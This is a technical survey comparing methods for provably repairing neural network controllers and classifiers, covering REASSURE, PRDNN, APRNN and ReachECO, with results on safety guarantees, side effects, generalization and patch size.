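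A controller returned by ReachECO can't reach an unsafe state from the initial states within the chosen number of steps. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the guarantee holds for all time. The search always ends, since the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite, but it may end without a repair. If some choice of actions for the cells would pass the verifier's checks, an exhaustive search finds a repair unless the solver runs out of time. A safe controller can fail these checks, because the boxes include some states that the system never reaches. Trying every action is too slow in practice, so Kresse and colleagues used short lists of candidates, such as full braking alone.

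Each changed cell becomes one patch. The controller already checks, for example, whether an input exceeds the third threshold and whether it exceeds the fourth, which is enough to tell whether the input lies between them. The guard combines these results for all the inputs to identify the cell. The circuit then reads that cell's correction from memory and adds it to the controller's whole-number output. Cells never overlap, so at most one correction applies, and unpatched cells get a correction of zero.

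Kresse and colleagues tested cruise control, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, and a car that steers around obstacles.

| Task | Patched cells | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, states with unavoidable collisions known | 91 (average of 5 controllers) | 2 s |
| Cruise control, only the collision itself specified | 153 (average of 5 controllers) | 19 s |
| Docking, controller 1 | 5 | 15 min |
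| Docking, controller 2 | 0 | 23 min |
| Docking, controller 3 | 3,309 | 65 min |
| Car steering | 39 | 42 s |

The cruise controllers crashed in 12 to 33% of simulated runs before the repair and in none afterwards. Their average reward, which is higher for gentler driving, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When ReachECO was given the states where collisions are unavoidable, it changed the action in 8.2% of the state space. Repeated fine-tuning and verification on the same controllers also ended in a proof, but changed the action in 96.9% of the state space.

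The third docking controller needed thousands of patches, which covered less than 0.001% of its cells but added about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly doubling the size of the circuit. Patching every safe cell from which one step could lead to an unsafe state would have added at least 120,000 lookup tables. The reachability analysis avoided most of these by ignoring states that the spacecraft never reaches.

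The original car controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible one after three steps. Some of the 39 patches cover cells that the simulated cars almost never entered. These patches may prevent rare accidents, or they may replace safe actions that the verifier could not prove safe. All three tasks have at most four state variables. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the number of patches could grow with it.

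A guard can switch on a safety checker instead of a stored correction. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses verification to divide the input space into safe and possibly unsafe regions. In the possibly unsafe regions, the system runs a shield, a program that checks the network's actions and replaces any that could be unsafe. This method doesn't need a fixed correction for each region, but unlike ReachECO, it does some of the safety reasoning during operation.

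### Hard and fading guards

REASSURE's two-input example shows the drawback of each kind of guard. With a fading guard, the patch lowered the output at (0.42, 0.88), just outside the repaired region, from 1.18 to 0.93. A hard guard would leave it at 1.18. But at (0.44, 0.88), on the border, the corrected output is 0.54, while with a hard guard, inputs just outside would have outputs close to 1.20. The fading guard spreads this difference of 0.66 over a distance of about 0.03 in x₁.

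A hard guard also has fewer settings that can go wrong, because a program that skips the patch outside the region needs neither the constant K nor the slope parameter γ from Fu and Li's formula.

The jump is the same kind of defect as in a decoupled network, but it is easier to locate because it occurs only at the border of the guarded region. An engineer can measure it and decide whether the controller tolerates it. The powered ankle may not tolerate a jump, whereas the actions of ReachECO's controllers already jump from cell to cell.

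When the inputs are whole numbers, a guard made of ReLUs can be as exact as a hard one. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) compiles decision rules and their exceptions into ReLU networks. If a condition has whole-number coefficients, an input either meets it or violates it by at least 1. A ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over that distance always outputs exactly 1 or 0, because no possible input lies on the slope. Another ReLU combines the conditions with the same formula as REASSURE's support network. One of the compiled networks, with 21,213 parameters and room for 48 exceptions, gave the same output as its rule on all 33 million valid inputs.

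The same construction should work for PatchPro's guard on digital images. A pixel usually has 256 levels, so an image outside a neighbourhood is at least one level beyond its border in some pixel, and a ramp one level wide would exactly separate the images inside from those outside. REASSURE's regions are harder to separate because their borders depend on the network's trained weights, and a valid image can lie so close to a border that the ramp would have to be extremely steep.

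## What each repair is proved to do

A repair method is sound if every network it returns meets the specification, and complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists. The methods differ in which inputs and activation functions these guarantees cover, and in how much a failed attempt proves.

| Method | Inputs it can cover | Activation functions | What it minimizes | What a failure proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
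| Goldberger and colleagues | Listed points | Piecewise linear | Weight change in one layer | No edit of that layer within the size limit works |
| PRDNN, points | Listed points | Almost any | Weight change in one value layer | No edit of that value layer works |
| PRDNN, regions | Regions of one or two dimensions | Piecewise linear | Weight change in one value layer | No edit of that value layer works |
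| APRNN | Points, and regions with listed corners | Any with linear pieces | Combined change in parameters and in outputs at the listed inputs | Only that the chosen layers and on/off states don't work |
| REASSURE | Whole linear regions | Piecewise linear | Largest change in output | Should not occur for one region with a satisfiable specification |

PRDNN's theorem for points requires only that the activation function have a slope almost everywhere, although Tao and colleagues note that its code supports only piecewise-linear functions. APRNN's theorem requires the function to be exactly straight over some stretches. Hardswish is, but GELU only approaches a straight line, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the GELU networks that Tao and colleagues repaired. Far from zero, GELU differs from a straight line by less than rounding error.

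PatchPro can also prove a repair for a whole neighbourhood, but only once its training loss reaches zero.

### Smallest in weights or smallest in outputs

Several of these methods return a "minimal" repair, but they measure minimality differently. Goldberger and colleagues compare the weights of two networks one by one, then define the distance between the networks as either the sum of the differences or the largest one. Sotoudeh and Thakur offer the same two options, and the choice between them can change the repair.

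In PRDNN's two-point example, the repair changes the second neuron's weight by c and its bias by d. Minimizing the total change gives c ≈ 1.13 and d = 0, while minimizing the largest change gives c = d = 0.68. Both repairs produce the required −0.2 at x = 1.5. At x = 2, where the original output was −1, they produce about 0.07 and −0.16 respectively.

Neither repair makes the smallest possible change to the outputs. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the first raises the output by up to 1.07 and the second by up to 0.84, but adding a constant 0.8 throughout would be enough. REASSURE looks for corrections of this kind. Its minimality theorem guarantees that, if the slope parameter γ is large enough, no ReLU network that meets the specification and is affine on the repaired region has a smaller maximum change in output than the patch.

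APRNN's linear program (LP) minimizes a mixture of parameter changes and output changes at the listed inputs, but does not account for output changes at other inputs. The result is minimal only for the chosen on/off states. When APRNN solves a series of LPs, each starts from the previous result, and the total change is not guaranteed to be minimal.

### REASSURE's theorems

Fu and Li prove their theorems for a single specification, which sets the same limits on the output for every input it covers. Besides minimality, they make four main claims:

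- **Soundness.** The repaired network meets the specification throughout every repaired linear region.
- **Completeness.** REASSURE always finds a repair.
- **Limited side effects.** If γ is large enough, the patch changes nothing in linear regions that don't touch the repaired one. A neighbouring region that met the specification before the repair still meets it afterwards.
- **Incremental repair.** A patch for a new region doesn't break a region that REASSURE has already repaired.

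Completeness is easy to achieve because an affine correction can always produce an acceptable output. The claim about side effects is much stronger, but it depends on γ. Fu and Li prove that some sufficient value exists but leave finding a lower bound to future work, so a user who sets γ to 10 doesn't know whether the theorem applies. In the two-input example, that setting made the transition strip about 0.045 wide. If a neighbouring region were narrower than this, the patch could extend past it and change a region that doesn't touch the repaired one.

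### Objections about conflicting specifications

Tao and colleagues argue that REASSURE is unsound when the specification differs between inputs, as it does for images with different labels, and they describe three cases.

Two faulty points can lie in the same linear region but need different outputs. An affine correction can often satisfy both, since it can favour different labels at different ends of the region. But REASSURE requires each point's output constraint to hold on the whole region, so the constraints conflict. According to Tao and colleagues, the tool doesn't detect this and returns an incorrect network. Putting both constraints into one LP would expose the conflict, and REASSURE could then report that it had found no repair, which would make it incomplete for such specifications but no longer unsound.

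The same problem arises when a faulty linear region overlaps two input regions with different specifications. Tao and colleagues write that REASSURE would add a separate patch for each specification, so both patches would act on the whole linear region.

The remaining case involves two adjacent linear regions with different specifications. Suppose the network outputs about 5 near their shared border, but the output must be at most 1 on the left and at most 3 on the right. The smallest corrections are −4 and −2. Applying both on the border would lower the output to about −1, which would violate both specifications if they also required nonnegative outputs. Fu and Li's stitching formula avoids this by applying only one correction on the border, that of the region that comes last in the order.

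The order then matters. If the right region comes last, the output on the border is 3, which is too high for the left region, and it stays too high for a short distance inside that region. If the left region comes last, the output on the border is 1, which both specifications allow. But if one side required at most 1 and the other at least 3, no network could satisfy both on the border.

Fu and Li's theorems assume a single specification, so these objections don't contradict them. But the theorems don't cover an ordinary use of the tool, correcting a batch of images with different labels. Because the method's main advantage is its guarantee, returning an incorrect network without warning is a serious failure.

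Fu and Li's later work doesn't respond to the objections. In *REGLO* (2024), Fu, Wang and colleagues describe REASSURE in two sentences about earlier methods, then repair networks by changing the last layer's weights. They choose that layer because editing it doesn't move the borders of the linear regions. The method enforces global robustness, as in Fu's *Neural network editing*, and they prove that it finds a repair whenever one exists. For this kind of property a repair always exists, because setting all the last-layer weights to zero makes the output constant, so the useful part of their result is that the weight change is minimal.

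### How a patch can break a correct neighbour

The side-effect theorem can fail when a network has several outputs, even with one consistent specification. The following counterexample is a new calculation based on Fu and Li's formula, and neither they nor Tao and colleagues have published it.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and three outputs:

y₁ = y₂ = 1 + max(0, x), y₃ = 2 + 2·max(0, x).

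For every input, the outputs must satisfy y₁ + y₂ − y₃ ≤ 0 and y₃ ≤ 2. In the region from x = −1 to x = 0, the outputs are (1, 1, 2), which meet both requirements. In the region from x = 0 to x = 1, y₁ + y₂ − y₃ stays at 0, but y₃ rises to 4 at x = 1, so this region needs repair.

The constant correction (−1, −1, −2) changes the outputs in the faulty region to (x, x, 2x), which meet the specification. Its largest entry has absolute value 2, and no correction that meets the specification can have a smaller maximum, because y₃ has to fall by 2 at x = 1. REASSURE's LP may therefore return this correction.

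Outside the region, the patch formula shrinks every entry towards zero by the same amount, K(1 − g), where g is the support and K is 2 here. At g = 0.5, each entry has shrunk by 1, so the two entries of −1 have reached zero, which leaves (0, 0, −1). The outputs there change from (1, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 1), and y₁ + y₂ − y₃ rises from 0 to 1, so an input that was correct now violates the specification.

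A larger γ doesn't help. With γ = 10 the violation peaks at x = −0.05, and with γ = 100 at x = −0.005, but its size is 1 in both cases. Contrary to the theorem, no γ is large enough to protect the neighbour for this patch.

The network's outputs can violate the specification partway through the transition, even though they satisfy it at both ends. The network has its full correction on the border and its old outputs at the outer edge. A straight path between these outputs would satisfy the specification throughout, because the specification is a set of linear inequalities. But the path bends because each entry of the patch reaches zero at a different place.

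REASSURE could avoid the problem in this example with the correction (−x, −x, −2x), which does no harm because it is zero on the border. But its largest size is the same, so the LP's objective does not favor it. Using a separate K for each output, here 1, 1 and 2, would also make all three entries fade together. That works for constant corrections but not for every correction that varies with the input.

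Specifications that compare only two outputs at a time are much safer, because shrinking two corrections by the same amount never widens the gap between them. For instance, corrections of −1 and −2 become −0.5 and −1.5, still 1 apart, and later 0 and −0.5, only 0.5 apart. The difference between the two outputs therefore stays between its old value and its fully corrected value. The old value is acceptable, and close to the border the fully corrected value is too, or very nearly so. Any remaining violation shrinks towards zero as γ grows, so a small safety margin in the specification can prevent it. The same reasoning applies to upper and lower limits on a single output.

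Class labels need only comparisons of this kind, and so do requirements that one ACAS Xu advisory score lower than another. REASSURE's claims hold for these under one consistent specification, given a safety margin and a large enough γ. For constraints that combine three or more outputs, soundness on the repaired region still holds, but the protection of correct neighbours does not. Incremental repair has the same gap, because a region that REASSURE has already repaired is a correct neighbour of the next patch.

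### Three points in one linear region

PRDNN and REASSURE both fail on the three-point specification that Tao and colleagues wrote for their one-input network:

y = 0.5·max(0, −x) − 0.5·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, 0.5x) − 0.5.

The points x = 2.5, 3 and 3.5 lie in one linear region. Both tools can produce only affine functions there, and no affine function meets all three requirements. PRDNN correctly reports that its LP has no solution, while the REASSURE tool returns an incorrect network.

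APRNN can put the bend between the points if the user chooses suitable reference points. For example, lowering the bias of the second neuron in the formula from −2 to −2.7 moves the bend from 2 to 2.7, and lowering the output bias from −0.5 to −0.85 brings the outputs down to the right level:

| x | Second neuron | Output before | Output after | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Off | 0.5 | 0.4 | At most 0.4 |
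| 3 | On | 0.5 | 0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| 3.5 | On | 0.5 | 0.5 | At most 0.5 |

The new output bias also lowers every output for x below 2 by 0.35, although nothing was wrong there.

A patch with its own bend could also meet the specification without moving the original border. REASSURE can't do this because its correction is affine, not because it uses a patch.

### ACAS Xu in five dimensions

Tao and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu network N2,9 on full five-dimensional boxes, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair it only on two-dimensional slices. Tao and colleagues considered the five safety properties that apply to this network, including φ8, and selected 24 small boxes that contained violations. In each box, the repaired network had to satisfy the properties and give the same advisory at every point.

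PRDNN couldn't take the boxes as input, so the researchers gave it 1,368 sample points from them instead.

| | APRNN | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 24 whole boxes | 1,368 points in the boxes |
| Repair time | 56 s | 848 s |
| Result in the boxes | Proved correct | Some violations remain |
| Unsafe inputs elsewhere that became safe | 100% | 92.58% |
| Safe inputs that became unsafe | 0.60% | 0.45% |

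APRNN corrected all 169,625 unsafe inputs in a separate test set, but it also made 0.60% of a set of about 284 million safe inputs unsafe. That is about 1.7 million new violations, about ten times the number of unsafe test inputs it corrected. The proof is valid for the 24 boxes but does not cover these violations, which lie outside them.

Tao and colleagues then removed that weakness by repairing the network for all five properties at once. They divided the properties' input regions, which they describe as the entire valid input space, into 230 boxes and split each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, with six corners each. APRNN repaired the network on all 27,600 simplices in 102 seconds, and the resulting network provably satisfies all five properties.

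This is the strongest safety guarantee in these comparisons, but the repair may have made the network worse in other ways. APRNN makes the network affine on every simplex, and neighbouring simplices share corners. A neuron can be on in one simplex and off in the next only if its sum is exactly zero at every corner they share. This leaves few places where the repaired function can bend, so it may be much simpler than the original. Checking safety properties wouldn't reveal the loss, because they typically rule out certain advisories without specifying which of the others is best. Tao and colleagues don't report how much of the original network's advice the repair preserved.

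### Why high-dimensional regions are difficult

PRDNN has to list every linear region inside the specified input region, and their number grows rapidly with dimension. To show the effect, Tao and colleagues rotated each of five foggy images of the digit 8 to seven angles and required the label 8 for every weighted average of an image's seven versions. APRNN needed only the 35 rotated images, which are the corners of the specified regions, and took 59 seconds.

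For PRDNN, the researchers replaced these regions with two-dimensional triangles between the corners. A sample of pieces from those triangles had 12,394 distinct corners, and the repair took 3,834 seconds. The repaired network still made errors elsewhere in the original regions.

REASSURE works from inequalities, so it can handle a single linear region in 784 dimensions, but the number of regions is a problem. Fu and Li prove that its running time is polynomial in the number of faulty linear regions. However, that number can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and REASSURE has no way to find all the faulty regions. On the two-dimensional pieces from the digit experiment, it hadn't finished after a day. Repairing 500 sampled regions took 9,958 seconds, and the repair came with no proof about the others.

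A solver can sometimes find the faulty regions without listing the correct ones. Fu and colleagues search for the linear region with the steepest slope, record it, exclude it and repeat until no remaining region is steep enough to violate their property. They expect only a small fraction of the linear regions to violate it. A similar search could supply REASSURE with regions to patch. But each search requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem that can take exponential time, and every region found would still need its own support network.

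APRNN's limit depends more on the region's shape than on its dimension. In 784 dimensions, a simplex has 785 corners, while a box, the usual shape in robustness specifications, has 2⁷⁸⁴. Tao and colleagues tried to reduce the number of corners by dividing the pixels into groups and changing all the pixels in a group by the same amount. With 14 groups, the region had 16,384 corners and the repair took 18,552 seconds, close to the 20,000-second limit.

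## How far each repair spreads: side effects and generalization

A guard limits side effects by applying the patch only to inputs in the repaired region. But the same cause, such as fog, can produce the same error in inputs far outside that region, where the guard keeps the patch off. A direct weight edit has no such check, so it changes outputs wherever the edited weights affect them, whether the old outputs were right or wrong.

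Suppose the last hidden layer of a digit classifier has three neurons, and a foggy 7 gives them the values 2, 0 and 1. The score for label 7 is one point too low. The smallest change to that label's output weights, measured by the sum of squares, adds 0.4, 0 and 0.2, because 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. This change also adds 0.92 to the label 7 score of another foggy 7, with hidden values 1.8, 0.2 and 1, which may be enough to correct it. It adds 0.1 to the label 7 score of a clean 2 with hidden values 0, 2 and 0.5, which does harm only if label 2 was winning by less than 0.1. A patch guarded by pixel values would raise the first image's score by 1 and leave the other two images' scores unchanged.

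REASSURE limits each patch to one linear region, and two images share a linear region only if every hidden neuron is in the same on/off state for both. If a network has 200 hidden neurons and each independently agrees 90% of the time, all 200 would agree for about one pair of images in 1.4 billion. Real neurons are not independent, but a region in such a network may well contain no real image other than the one being repaired.

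### Unrelated mistakes on ordinary digits

Fu and Li trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which got 98.0% of the MNIST test digits right. They repaired up to 100 of its mistakes on the same test set. The table shows the results for 100 mistakes. The largest possible change in output is 1.

| Method | Test accuracy | Net change outside the repair set (points) | Average output change, all images | Average output change near repaired images |
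|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 99.0% | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Retraining on the original data | 99.0% | 0.0 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| PRDNN, first hidden layer | 96.1% | −2.9 | 0.092 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.9% | −17.1 | 0.238 | 0.80 |

The third column is a new calculation that leaves out the repaired images. The test set has 10,000 digits, so correcting 100 of them raises accuracy by exactly one percentage point, and REASSURE gained exactly that much. Its gains from repairing 10, 20 and 50 images also match the number of images repaired. To the precision of these figures, the patches had no net effect on accuracy for the other digits. PRDNN corrected the same 100 images, but the number of other digits it classified correctly fell by about 290.

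PRDNN's accuracy loss may depend on which layer is repaired. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs of SqueezeNet, accuracy fell most when early layers were repaired, and Fu and Li repaired only the first hidden layer here.

### Removing a watermark

Some owners watermark a network by training it to give chosen labels to a secret set of images, so they can later prove the network is theirs. To remove the watermark, a repair has to change the network's label for each of those images. Fu and Li compared REASSURE with the solver-based weight edits of Goldberger and colleagues. They couldn't run that team's code, so they tested the repaired networks the team had published.

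| Watermark images removed | Accuracy on digits, REASSURE | Accuracy on digits, solver's weight edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 57.1% |
| 25 | 96.8% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 96.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 96.8% | 5.1% |

Both methods removed every watermark, and the original accuracy was also 96.8%. Random guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right, so the larger weight edits not only erased what the network had learned but also made it favour wrong labels. The solver searched for the smallest change to the output weights, with no requirement to keep ordinary digits correct.

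This damage helps the watermark's owner, because a thief who removes the watermark this way is left with a useless network. A local patch defeats that protection by removing the watermark while keeping the network usable.

### Mirror-image situations in collision avoidance

HCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs. Fu and Li repaired one of its networks, which has five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The network should output "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but it did not in 87 linear regions. To measure side effects, Fu and Li used the mirror-image rule, "strong left" for an intruder approaching from the right. The network already satisfied this rule in 79 linear regions, and they counted how many of those regions violated it after each repair.

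| Faulty regions repaired | Correct regions broken: REASSURE | PRDNN, first layer | PRDNN, last layer | Accuracy: REASSURE | PRDNN, first layer | PRDNN, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 4% | 16% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 98.1% | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 66% | 98.1% | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| 87 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 97.8% | 85.6% | 70.5% |

The original accuracy was 97.9%. Repairing the last layer lowered it more than repairing the first, the reverse of the pattern in SqueezeNet. This may be because an edit to the output weights can enforce "strong right" by raising its score almost everywhere, including in situations that call for "strong left".

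The last-layer results for 20, 50 and 87 regions are identical except for running time, probably because the linear program found the same edit each time. If so, the edit for 20 regions had already corrected the other 67, and the same spread that broke two-thirds of the mirror-image regions also repaired most of the faulty ones.

REASSURE's patches spread less than PRDNN's first-layer repair. After repairing 10 regions, REASSURE had changed the outputs across the whole area of the "strong right" rule by an average of 0.000, while PRDNN had changed them by 0.316. REASSURE's average change rose to 0.459 only when all 87 regions had patches.

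This task suits a guard because Fu and Li could list every faulty region. A repair therefore doesn't need to generalize beyond those regions, and any change it makes elsewhere is a side effect.

### A patch in feature space

For larger images, Fu and Li modified the image classifier AlexNet to choose among ten labels and repaired it on natural adversarial images, a collection of difficult photographs also used in other repair experiments. They started the patch at the third-to-last hidden layer so that its guard worked on features instead of pixels.

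| Images repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN, last layer | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5% | 82.1% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| 20 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 68.5% | 82.9% |
| 50 | 81.3% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 82.1% |

These accuracies are for ordinary photographs, on which the network scored 83.1% before repair. With 50 images, retraining corrected only 96% of the repair set. REASSURE now had a small side effect of up to 1.8 points, because photographs outside the repair set can have features inside the patched regions or their strips. With 20 images repaired, the average change in output was only 0.0012, so the photographs that changed label must have been classified by a narrow margin before the repair.

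With 10 or 20 images, PRDNN lost only slightly more accuracy than REASSURE. The gap became large at 50 images, when a single layer had to satisfy many unrelated corrections at once.

### Foggy digits

Tao and colleagues repaired digit classifiers on 100 images with fog added by software. They measured drawdown on 10,000 clean digits and generalization on 9,000 other foggy digits. The original networks classified fewer than 20% of those 9,000 correctly.

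| Network | Method | Drawdown (points) | Generalization (points) | Break-even share of foggy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 neurons wide | APRNN | 1.28 | 31.53 | 4% |
| | PRDNN | 2.13 | 23.34 | 8% |
| 9 layers, 100 neurons wide | APRNN | 2.72 | 19.13 | 12% |
| | PRDNN | 9.55 | 9.18 | 51% |
| 9 layers, 200 neurons wide | APRNN | 1.38 | 24.69 | 5% |
| | PRDNN | 3.92 | 6.55 | 37% |
| All three | REASSURE | 0 | 0 | none |
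| All three | Lookup table | 0 | 0 | none |

Every method corrected all 100 foggy images listed for repair. In principle, each REASSURE patch covers infinitely many images, but the patches had no net effect on the 9,000 other foggy images.

The last column is a new calculation from Tao and colleagues' results. If a share f of all inputs is foggy, APRNN's repair of the smallest network gains 31.53f points of accuracy and loses 1.28(1 − f). The edit therefore makes the network more accurate overall when f is above about 4%. Below that share, the patch or the lookup table is better. PRDNN's repair of the nine-layer, 100-wide network raises overall accuracy only if more than half of the inputs are foggy.

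Even the best of these repairs left the network wrong on about half of the other foggy digits. A repair can also lose more accuracy on clean digits than it gains on other foggy ones, even though fog is the shared cause of the errors. When APRNN repaired 100 foggy images on the digit classifier with GELU, accuracy fell by 42 points on clean digits and rose by only 13.80 on other foggy ones. With 10 images, it fell by 13.24 and rose by 6.49. Only a repair of a single image gained more than it lost, and both changes were small.

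### Rotated digits

The region repairs of five foggy 8s, each rotated to seven angles, give a more direct comparison. Tao and colleagues tested generalization on other foggy 8s at the same seven angles and on the original five images at every degree from −30 to 30. Before the repair, the network got about 36% of each test set right.

| Method | Repaired inputs | Drawdown on clean digits (points) | Gain on other foggy 8s (points) | Gain on the same 8s at other angles (points) |
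|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | The whole regions | −0.07 | 60.98 | 63.53 |
| PRDNN | Two-dimensional pieces | −0.07 | 53.97 | 61.5 |
| APRNN | 500 sampled points | 0 | 48.85 | 52.31 |
| REASSURE | 500 linear regions around those points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup function | The whole regions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repairs in the third and fourth rows start from the same 500 points. APRNN's weight edit corrected about half of each test set without reducing accuracy on clean digits, while REASSURE's patches corrected nothing beyond the 500 points. Repairing the whole regions brought accuracy on the two test sets to about 97.5% and 99.3%.

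The lookup function failed even on the same five digits at other angles, although its guard covers every weighted average of the seven versions. Averaging a digit at 0° with its copy at 10° produces two faint, overlapping digits, whereas rotating it by 5° produces one sharp digit. That sharp digit is outside the region the guard covers, so the guard leaves the network's own answer in place.

The evidence for these gains has a serious gap because both generalization sets contain only 8s. A repair that made the network answer "8" for most foggy images would score almost perfectly. The drawdown figure rules this out for clean digits, but Tao and colleagues don't report accuracy on foggy digits with other labels. The previous experiment covered all ten digits, so it is better evidence that a correction for fog can generalize.

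### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Fu and Li conclude that REASSURE significantly outperforms earlier methods in locality and side effects, while Tao and colleagues conclude that APRNN is the best overall. Their measurements largely agree. In both papers, REASSURE does almost no damage to ordinary inputs and PRDNN usually does some. The two teams differ in what they repaired and what they counted.

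Fu and Li's digit classifier misclassified about 200 of 10,000 test digits. Once 100 of those were repaired, even perfect generalization could add only one more percentage point of accuracy. The network was already accurate, so its remaining errors probably had many different causes. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, fog caused more than 7,000 errors in the generalization set. A weight edit could score tens of points higher on that set than a patch that left the network's output on those images unchanged.

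Fu and Li report the average change in output, both overall and near the repaired inputs, and treat smaller changes as better in both places. But when nearby inputs share the same fault, the user may want a large change there. Their accuracy figures include any errors a repair corrects beyond those it targeted, but the test sets left little room for such corrections.

Fu and Li use "generalization" to mean that a patch corrects undetected errors in the same linear region, which their theorem guarantees for a consistent specification. Tao and colleagues use it to mean that a patch corrects other images with the same kind of fault. REASSURE generalizes in the first sense, but in Tao and colleagues' tests it did not generalize at all in the second. Sotoudeh and Thakur's definition requires only that the generalization set be similar to the repair set without overlapping it, so each researcher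 has to decide what counts as similar.

Neither paper tests the version of REASSURE most likely to generalize, a feature-space patch for a shared fault. Fu and Li leave this to future work, and their AlexNet experiment couldn't show it because natural adversarial images have no common feature through which a correction could generalize. Tao and colleagues patched foggy digits in pixel space, so the 0% result applies to pixel-space patches. How well feature-space patches generalize is still an open question.

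### An independent comparison

You et al. tested REASSURE alongside 15 other methods. One of the researchers had helped develop two of those methods, but none had worked on REASSURE. They kept the images used for repair separate from those used for the final test, which avoids the overlap in Fu and Li's digit experiment. They also grouped the methods by what each one changes.

| Group | Share of held-out errors corrected | Share of all test inputs newly broken | Relative change in accuracy |
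|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Selected layers, including REASSURE | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

The first two columns of figures are percentages of different totals. For a network that gets 90% of its inputs right, correcting 5.99% of its errors fixes 0.6% of all inputs, which is less than the 0.94% newly broken.

The ranking fits the idea that changes which spread further both correct and cause more errors, but it is weak evidence about REASSURE. The layer group contains only REASSURE and a solver-based method that edits weights, and REASSURE ran on only two of the five datasets because it needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers. The study did not include PRDNN or APRNN.

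The same tradeoff is clearer in individual methods. Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections are easier, fixed 36.49% of the errors but introduced new errors on 12.39% of inputs. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, introduced almost no new errors but also fixed almost none. Of the 63 combinations of method and dataset that ran successfully, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy.

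You et al. recommend layer-level methods such as REASSURE for medical diagnosis and industrial control, where new errors are especially dangerous. In tests on handwritten digits, REASSURE introduced errors on only 0.14% of the test images. But it also made the network easier to attack, raising the success rate of adversarial examples by about 10% relative to the rate before the repair.

When a repair has spread too far, running the old and repaired networks together and averaging their confidence in each label can reduce the side effects. In one example, this lowered the number of newly misclassified inputs. Unlike a guard, this method doesn't need a description of the faulty region, but it can cancel a correction if the old network gave the wrong label very high confidence.

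### Isolated and systematic faults

A request to delete one person's data from a health-monitoring model is an isolated fault. Li and colleagues handle such requests with patches that make the model misclassify the withdrawn record. They reject coarser methods, such as forgetting an entire class, because these can make predictions worse for people who made no request. A tight guard is the right choice here because the patch's "correction" is a deliberate error, and any generalization would spread it to similar patients.

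A camera system that misreads signs in fog has a systematic fault. The engineer may have a hundred examples, but drivers will meet thousands of others, so a repair limited to the examples would be almost worthless. A weight edit is the better starting point, as long as the engineer also tests it on clear images and on foggy signs of every kind. Some guarded methods also try to reach new inputs. PatchPro, presented in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, assigns existing patches to inputs outside every repaired neighbourhood.

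*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) compares how neurons behave on ordinary and adversarially attacked inputs, then adjusts or switches off the suspicious neurons. The weights stay the same, but the change applies to every input. Repairing a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, and in some cases switching off one neuron improved it by 20%. The gain from so small a change suggests that many failures under attack also share part of their cause.

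Engineers often don't know which kind of fault they have. They can find out by making a weight edit using only some of the inputs the network gets wrong, then testing the edited network on the rest. If it now gets many of those right, the inputs probably share a cause and the spread is useful. If it gets few right, the edit mostly causes side effects, and a guarded patch can correct the known cases with less damage.

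## Network size, memory and running time

An in-place edit adds nothing to a network's size or running time. A decoupled network adds a fixed amount, however many inputs it repairs. Patches add more with every repaired region.

A digit classifier that Tao and colleagues repaired has 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ten outputs. Its first layer has 78,500 parameters, its second 10,100 and its output layer 1,010, for a total of 89,610.

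### The cost of a second channel

A simple implementation of a decoupled network stores every weight twice, for a total of 179,220 parameters here. The two channels differ only in the repaired layer, so, as Tao and colleagues point out, a program could store just the original network and one extra layer.

The extra computation is harder to avoid. Layers before the repaired one produce the same values in both channels, so the program can run them once. From the repaired layer on, the values differ, so every hidden layer has to run twice, even where both channels use the same weights. The output layer runs only once, because the activation channel has no more neurons to switch on or off.

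| Repaired layer | Extra parameters | Extra multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 78,500 | 88,400 (99%) |
| Second hidden layer | 10,100 | 10,000 (11%) |
| Output layer | None, if the new weights replace the old | None |

Sotoudeh and Thakur call the computational overhead small, which is true of a repair near the output but not of one in the first layer. In a convolutional network, an extra layer can take little memory and still be slow, because it applies the same few weights at many positions in the image.

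### Counting the parameters of a patch

A REASSURE patch for one linear region has three parts:

- The affine correction needs one weight per input and a constant for each output, or (inputs + 1) × outputs.
- The support network needs one inequality per hidden neuron, each with one coefficient per input and a constant, or (inputs + 1) × hidden neurons.
- The bound K adds one more number.

The total per region is

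(inputs + 1) × (outputs + hidden neurons) + 1.

For the example classifier, this is 785 × 210 + 1 = 164,851. Repairing a single region therefore nearly triples the network's size. The patch also adds 421 ReLUs to the original 200, which makes more work for a verifier.

Tao and colleagues also repaired 500 regions of a deeper classifier, with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each patch had 785 × 810 + 1 = 635,851 parameters, and the network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318,075,710, about 2,117 times its original size. Evaluating one image took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory.

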